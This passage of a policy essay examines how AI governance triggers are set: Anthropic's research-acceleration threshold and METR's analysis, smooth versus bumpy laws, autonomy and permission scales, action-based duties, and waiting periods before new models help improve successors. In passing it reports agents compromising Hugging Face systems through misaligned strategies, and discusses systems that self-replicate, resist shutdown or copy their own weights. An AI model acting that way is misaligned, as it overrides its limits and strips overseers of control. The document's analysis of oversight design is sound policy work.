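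The measured speed-up depends on which period we use as the baseline, and more tests would not settle that choice. Suppose an index stands at 100, and then at 110, 122 and 142 after one, two and three years. If we date the change of pace to the end of the first year, progress went from 10 points a year to 16, a ratio of 1.6. If we date it to the end of the second, the same scores give a change from 11 points a year to 20, a ratio of 1.8. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic's ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on where it split the trend, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

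METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. If the normal pace was 11 points a year instead of 10, a recent pace of 19 is an acceleration by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.9. But Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to the first reasoning models in 2024, so METR's baseline may already include some unusually fast progress. Anthropic can choose between baselines by asking what the threshold is for. If it is worried that its safeguards won't keep up, it should probably compare the recent pace with the pace its safety staff have kept up with before.

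Lewis's objection to such indexes applies here because "twice as fast" treats equal steps on the index as equal amounts of progress. Suppose a model gains 10 points in one year and its successor gains 19 in the next. If every ten points double what a model can do, the second year's gain was about 5.5 times the first. If every ten points halve the distance to perfect performance, it was about 0.7 times the first, which is a slowdown. These are extreme cases, but with estimates this close to 2, even modestly unequal steps could move Anthropic across the threshold. METR also noted that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work.

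METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, although factors other than AI probably did much to start the acceleration in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

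Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on the baseline. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic has then reached the threshold if we measure against the old rate, but it is only about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as it would be today without AI. To double against that second baseline, with the same share due to AI, Anthropic would have to improve its models at nearly 2.7 times the old rate, which is inside METR's interval but close to the top.

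Experiments could reduce the uncertainty about causes. For example, Anthropic could have a few teams work without AI for a month and compare their progress with that of similar teams that still use it, though it would be reluctant to slow any team down. Publishing the redacted evidence would help outsiders other than METR, which has seen it and is still unsure.

The policy's wording would remain vague even if Anthropic published everything. AI must plausibly account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, and 80 per cent surely qualifies, but 30 per cent might not. "Expect" is vaguer still. Anthropic presumably wrote the threshold because it thought AI might one day double the pace of research, so "expect" must mean fairly soon and fairly likely, but how soon and how likely is unclear. Anthropic could fix this without any new measurements by specifying, say, a better-than-even chance of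 doubling the pace within a year, with AI responsible for at least half of the increase.

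## Graduated duties and triggers based on actions

However precisely Anthropic defines "expect", its threshold still brings in all the safeguards at once when a company goes from improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before to 2.0 times, even though a rise from 1.2 to 1.9 makes no difference. Kolber calls such rules "bumpy", because a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic legal effect and sometimes has none. In a "smooth" law, a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result.

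### Smooth and bumpy laws

One of Kolber's examples comes from American accident law. Many states used to give injured people nothing if their own carelessness had contributed even slightly to the injury. Most states have since adopted comparative negligence, which in its pure form only reduces the payment by the injured person's share of the fault. Suppose a cyclist who was not to blame loses $100,000 in a crash, but the jury wrongly assigns the cyclist 5 per cent of the fault. That mistake costs the cyclist $100,000 under the old rule and $5,000 under pure comparative negligence.

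Criminal law is often bumpier. In 1993 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. "Using" such a weapon in a drug crime carried a minimum sentence of 30 years, and the Court held that trading a gun counts as using it. Kolber thinks the ordinary meaning of "using" doesn't settle the question, and that a plausible moral theory would let a marginal case add only modestly to the sentence. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, likewise describes the law as full of places where a minuscule change in harm or culpability can drastically change the result. As Kolber argued in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), the leading theories of punishment are smooth, so bumpy offences fit them badly.

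Kolber separates the distinction between smooth and bumpy laws from Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. A fee of €1 for every unattended minute is a smooth rule. "No more than 8 unattended hours" is also a rule, but it is bumpy, like the standard "no excessive autonomy", so making a law more precise doesn't make it smoother.

Suppose the safety duties for AI agents add up to 100 units of work. If one threshold triggers all of them, a regulator who misjudges a borderline system gives its maker 100 units too many or too few. If the duties rise in five equal steps, an error at any one step adds or removes only 20 units.

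This gain is partly an illusion, because more systems sit near five borders than near one. If the regulator misjudges ten systems at each border, the single switch misplaces 1,000 units of work (10 × 100), and the five steps also misplace 1,000 (5 × 10 × 20). The total is the same, but it is spread over 50 companies instead of 10. Spreading it is still an improvement if big mistakes do disproportionate damage, for instance because a small company could absorb 20 unnecessary units but would abandon its product over 100.

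Graduated duties bring a larger gain for systems that nobody misjudges. Suppose systems are spread evenly along a scale, and the ideal amount of duty rises steadily along it from 0 to 100. A single switch in the middle gives every system either 0 or 100, so a system that should have 40 units has none. On average, systems get 25 units too many or too few. If each system instead gets the nearest of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the average error is 5 and the largest is 10.

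All this assumes that the ideal duty rises steadily with autonomy. If harm jumps at some level of autonomy, the ideal duty may jump there too. Five steps would then impose needless duties on harmless systems below the jump and duties that are too light on dangerous systems just above it.

### Levels based on the user's role

Graduated duties need levels, and in 2025 Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five, defined by what is left for the user to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Liu and colleagues also summarise them and assign a risk tier to each.

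| Level | User's role | What the user does | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the agent, which acts on command | Low |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the agent | Low |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Medium |
| 4 | Approver | Approves actions only in specified risky situations | Medium |
| 5 | Observer | Monitors the agent and can stop it in an emergency | High |

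Feng and colleagues also proposed autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. A coding model might be certified for level 4 when working on a test copy of a website, but only for level 2 on the live customer database. The certifier would not have to decide whether the model is an agent.

The levels also have borderline cases. In approval mode, the coding model plans the work by itself but asks before every edit. Zheng and colleagues' summary puts users who approve actions beforehand at level 1. But the model takes the lead and consults the programmer, which sounds like level 3. It probably isn't at level 4, even though the programmer approves every edit, because a level 4 "approver" is involved only when the stakes are high. On Liu and colleagues' tiers, the risk is low or medium depending on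 whether the model is at level 1 or level 3.

Other scales use the same words differently. Zheng and colleagues' scale of what agents can do gives the AI, rather than the user, example roles that run from tool and assistant through junior and senior operator to plant manager. An "operator" is therefore a fairly capable machine on this scale but a person in charge of everything on the other, so a certificate or contract that used the word would have to name the scale.

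### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil think many scales of autonomy confuse capability with permission. Companies separate the two when managing their staff. A junior accountant may have the skill to approve a large payment but still need a manager's signature.

They therefore rate each system twice. Capability runs from C1, for a model that only returns results when someone calls it, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. Permission also has five levels:

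- At A1, a person calls the agent to do one limited task.
- At A2, the agent advises but doesn't act.
- At A3, it carries out tasks under supervision.
- At A4, it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- At A5, people set policies and the agent makes the decisions.

The capability rating sets the highest permission level the system could have. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before using it. ExxonMobil applied this process to a data engineering agent, which it rated as highly capable but deliberately limited to a lower permission level.

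Rating a system's capability separately from its permissions would also help lawmakers match duties to dangers. A thief who steals a model's weights can ignore any limits its owner set, so a duty to protect the weights should depend on capability. A duty to have someone check the model's work should depend mostly on permissions, because a highly capable model that is only allowed to suggest code needs less oversight than a mediocre one that is allowed to publish it.

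But a permission is only useful if something enforces it. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* points out that telling an agent to respect a spending limit gives little protection if the payment system lets it spend more. To check a rating of A2, an inspector would have to look at the accounts and tools the agent can use, as well as its instructions.

The ratings don't remove vagueness either. C1 covers "low-level" reasoning and C2 "high-level" reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' example of C1 is a market forecast based only on past prices, and they admit that the line between perceiving and reasoning is blurred. A3 is also broad. It allows actions that a human approves, that people can reverse, or that come with some other means of limiting the harm. It therefore covers both approval mode and a model that edits files overnight without asking, as long as someone can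 restore the old versions.

### How a scale can turn back into a switch

Liu and colleagues go further and specify duties for each tier of risk. For example, systems in the lowest tier need documentation and logs, those in the middle tier also need an off switch and closer monitoring, and those in the highest also need checks by an outside body. An organisation scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, how far damage could spread, how sensitive the data is and whether people can undo its actions.

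A simple average would hide serious dangers. An agent with a 3 for irreversible actions and a 1 for everything else averages 14/12, or about 1.17, which looks very safe. Liu and colleagues avoid this by putting any system with at least one 3 in the highest tier.

They also use the average to help separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and any such score takes the system out of the lowest tier anyway. The tier therefore depends almost entirely on the worst score. There are 3^12 = 531,441 possible sets of twelve scores, of which one is low-risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345 are high. Real agents won't be spread evenly over these sets, but a careful scorer could easily put nearly all of them in the top tier.

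An assistant that only answers questions about medical records would be in the same tier as an unsupervised agent that makes irreversible payments, because the assistant handles sensitive data. Both would have the same controls, although the assistant mainly needs limits on who can use it and the payment agent needs someone to approve large transfers. Attaching each duty to the dimension that makes it necessary, such as data sensitivity or irreversibility, would suit both systems better.

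### Banning full autonomy

Graduated duties can also end in a prohibition. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Mitchell and others that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. This is still a cutoff, but it is at the top of the scale, where being too lenient would presumably be most dangerous.

"Fully" sounds more precise than "substantially" because it suggests a maximum. A glass is completely full when it can hold no more, but nobody is completely tall, because height has no maximum. Full autonomy might similarly be the point at which no human is involved.

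If we read the ban that strictly, it is clear but easy to avoid. Even at Feng and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, the user can shut the agent down in an emergency. A company could add an emergency stop button, or have the agent ask one question a year, and truthfully say that its product isn't fully autonomous. If we read the ban loosely, so that a button nobody is there to press doesn't count, we need to know how often somebody must be there. An agent that a person checks every hour is presumably allowed. The sorites series then runs through checks every two hours, every day and every month, with no obvious place for the ban to begin.

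The vagueness might matter less near the top of the scale if few products are there, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. But their forecast covers one kind of company, and coding agents already work unsupervised for hours. If customers keep asking for fewer interruptions, more products will approach the threshold.

Another option is to prohibit particular features. The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a March 2026 statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio and Richard Branson among others, opposing the building of systems that replicate themselves and resist being switched off. Inspectors can test for these features more easily than for full autonomy, for example by giving a stop command and checking whether the system stops. They would still have to decide how long a system may take to stop, and whether one that copies itself in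 2 per cent of attempts counts as able to replicate. But these questions are narrower than how much human involvement is enough, and experiments can inform the answers.

### Duties attached to an action

Some rules apply when a system takes a specific action, however autonomous the system is. For example, a company could require human approval before any software deletes a customer database. The rule would apply in both approval mode and unattended mode, so nobody would have to classify how autonomous either one is.

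Many private contracts take the opposite approach. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that many large companies now forbid their suppliers to use any agentic AI. A supplier that used an agent to schedule its own staff would be in breach, even if the agent never touched the customer's data. A clause that forbade suppliers to give software access to that data without permission would address the customer's actual worry and still allow the scheduling agent.

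Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), already focuses mainly on what firms and their products do. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a company may need authorisation if its agents provide payment services, arrange credit or give financial advice, and calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand household spending. If an update lets it recommend loans, its maker may need authorisation as a credit broker, even though the assistant is no more autonomous than before.

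The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators. On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement about personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that organisations that deploy autonomous agents are still responsible for how they use them and for obeying existing law. For example, a shop is responsible for a misleading offer even if its agent wrote it without help.

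This principle needs no cutoff, since it applies to both autocomplete and an agent that runs all night. It also removes the incentive to stop supervising software that companies would have if they became less responsible as the software became more autonomous. But it doesn't specify how much supervision is enough. The FCA expects the firms it regulates to know how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need, so the amount of care still varies with autonomy. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that companies want outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy.

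The principle also leaves companies to argue about which of them is responsible. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A small retailer may have agreed to those terms with no way to check how the agent behaves.

A European Commission proposal from November 2026 combines levels with action-based duties. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the proposal would cover software that can enter into contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none, and they could change this choice at any time. Whatever they chose, the agent would need their confirmation if its provider was paid for proposing the deal or had a conflict of interest with the seller.

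A consumer can therefore pick almost any degree of autonomy, but one kind of contract always needs a human. The trigger for this requirement is partly sharp and partly vague. A one-cent commission clearly counts as payment, but it is much less clear whether a provider has a conflict of interest because it hopes to sell advertising to the same shop next year. The proposal also has to define the software it covers, but few companies will have reason to argue about the definition because it is broad enough to include systems under human oversight.

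### How irreversible is irreversible?

The most popular trigger is probably whether people can undo an action. Consumers seem to care about this too. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a report by the same UK regulators, which found that people worry far more about an unauthorised payment they cannot undo than about a bad café recommendation. In one survey it cites, 66 per cent trusted AI to compare prices and 11 per cent to place an order.

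Zheng and colleagues give two clear cases. People can restore the old code if a coding agent saves changes in a system that keeps every earlier version, but they may not be able to reverse the reaction if an agent sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

Many actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible. A company can restore a deleted database from last night's backup, but it loses today's orders. It can ask for a mistaken payment back, but recovering the money may take a day or require a lawsuit. Restoring old code doesn't repay customers who lost money while the faulty version was running. How reversible an action is depends on how long the repair takes, what it costs and who suffers in the meantime.

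A rule can use this degree directly. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is a mistake, a human reviewer catches half the mistakes, and each review costs €2. Let p be the size of the payment and q the share of a mistaken payment that the company would never recover. A review is worth its cost if

0.5 × 0.001 × q × p > 2,

so p must be more than €4,000/q. If the money is always lost, q is 1 and people should review payments above €4,000. If the company usually gets back 90 per cent, q is 0.1 and the limit rises to €40,000. The company has to estimate q, but it doesn't have to decide whether the payment is "irreversible".

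A mistake near this threshold also has little effect. If an unrecoverable €3,900 payment goes through without a review, the company saves €2 and accepts an average loss of €1.95. Misclassifying a whole product, however, can impose a year of unnecessary paperwork or remove every safeguard. Rules about actions require many more decisions, but each has much smaller consequences.

Limits on single actions miss harm that builds up over many actions. ITWeb notes that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss. An agent that wrongly approved 2,000 refunds of €50 would lose €100,000, though no single refund would come near a €4,000 limit. The payment system could keep a running total and trigger a review whenever the agent had paid out €4,000 since the last review, or every 80 refunds in this example.

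Rules are harder to write for actions that nobody expected. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's admission that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an internal research model and to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A rule requiring approval for payments and deletions would not have helped, and a rule requiring approval for hacking would have worked only if something had recognised the hacking and blocked it. The more freely an agent can choose its methods, the less complete any list of dangerous actions will be, so such a list can't entirely replace duties based on the agent's general autonomy and capability.

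### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a trigger for one particularly important action, using a new AI model to improve later ones. His five principles for legislation include a speed limit on this recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

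Amodei thinks people too often treat self-improvement as something that either happens or doesn't. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to filter training data and make their chips work more efficiently. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached that extreme. Amodei wants a principled line between the two, and suggests that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the period much longer.

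An inspector would need to know the day the model was ready and the day it began to help with research. Nobody would have to measure how much of the research AI does, which Anthropic and METR found difficult. Customers might be able to use the model between those two days.

The rule still has vague parts. If a company releases a slightly better model every few weeks, perhaps none of them is "significantly" more capable than the one before. Regulators could again use a fixed baseline, such as the last model that completed a waiting period. Another remedy is to make the wait proportional to the improvement, say 5 days for each point on a capability index. A 12-point improvement would then wait 60 days, and twelve improvements of one point would wait 5 days each, which also makes 60. Splitting a big release into small ones would gain nothing. (This assumes that every point is worth the same,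 which Lewis gives us reason to doubt.)

It is also unclear what counts as enhancing a future model. Designing its training method clearly does, but it is harder to say whether the new model would be enhancing it by repairing a tool that researchers use for everything, or by finding a safety technique that also makes models more useful. A company could avoid most of these arguments by keeping the new model off its research computers, but then the model couldn't help with safety research either.

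Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, likes waiting periods but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. In the group's forecasting model, such a period would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, though the word "significantly" leaves unclear whether small improvements count.

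Lifland estimates that Anthropic's own 14-day trial waiting period would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept using it. The one-off six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers could keep working in the meantime. If these estimates are roughly right, which action a rule restricts and whether the restriction is permanent matter more than how long any one delay lasts.

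### When a single line is better

Graduated duties give people more to argue about. With five borders instead of one, more companies will have a product near a border, and every change to a product might move it across one. Each border is as open to a sorites argument as the original. If 2 per cent of products are near each border, five borders put about 10 per cent in doubt. For 1,000 products, that means about 100 disputes instead of 20. If each dispute requires €20,000 of legal advice, the total cost rises from €400,000 to about €2 million.

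But companies should spend less on each dispute because less is at stake. Paying a lawyer €20,000 to avoid €5,000 of extra record-keeping would lose money. The extra levels cost more than they are worth mainly when the law requires an expensive assessment at every boundary between levels, even where the duties differ little.

Labels can also give a small step large consequences. Kolber suspects that judges who are free to choose a sentence still give weight to the name of the crime the jury chose. Similarly, moving a product from "medium" to "high" risk might require only 20 more units of work from a company, but hospitals might then refuse to buy anything labelled high-risk. A regulator could reduce this effect by listing the duties that apply to a product without grading the product as a whole.

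The case for a single line is stronger when a company has to keep a promise against its own interests. If the company promises to increase its safety work gradually as its models become more autonomous, it can find a reason each month why the newest model needs only a little more, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken the promise. If it promises that no model will ever be able to copy its own weights to an outside computer, giving one model that permission breaks the promise, and an auditor can check for it. Painter's worry about losing tripwires applies here, because a gradual duty lets the company dismiss each small shortfall as harmless even as the shortfalls add up.

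Duties that can't be divided, such as getting a licence, need a cutoff too. A cutoff is also better than a graduated duty where harm increases suddenly or where people have to decide in seconds. For example, an on-call engineer should not have to calculate an agent's level of autonomy before stopping it from deleting files.

Smoothing works best for duties that a company can do more or less of, such as monitoring, testing and keeping records, especially when harm rises gradually and the company already measures what the duty depends on. A rule can then reserve sharp lines for a few actions. For the coding model, the company might keep basic logs in every mode and have people check a larger share of the edits as the model makes more of them unasked. Deleting a customer database would always need a person's approval, even if the model had already stopped for approval 300 times that day.
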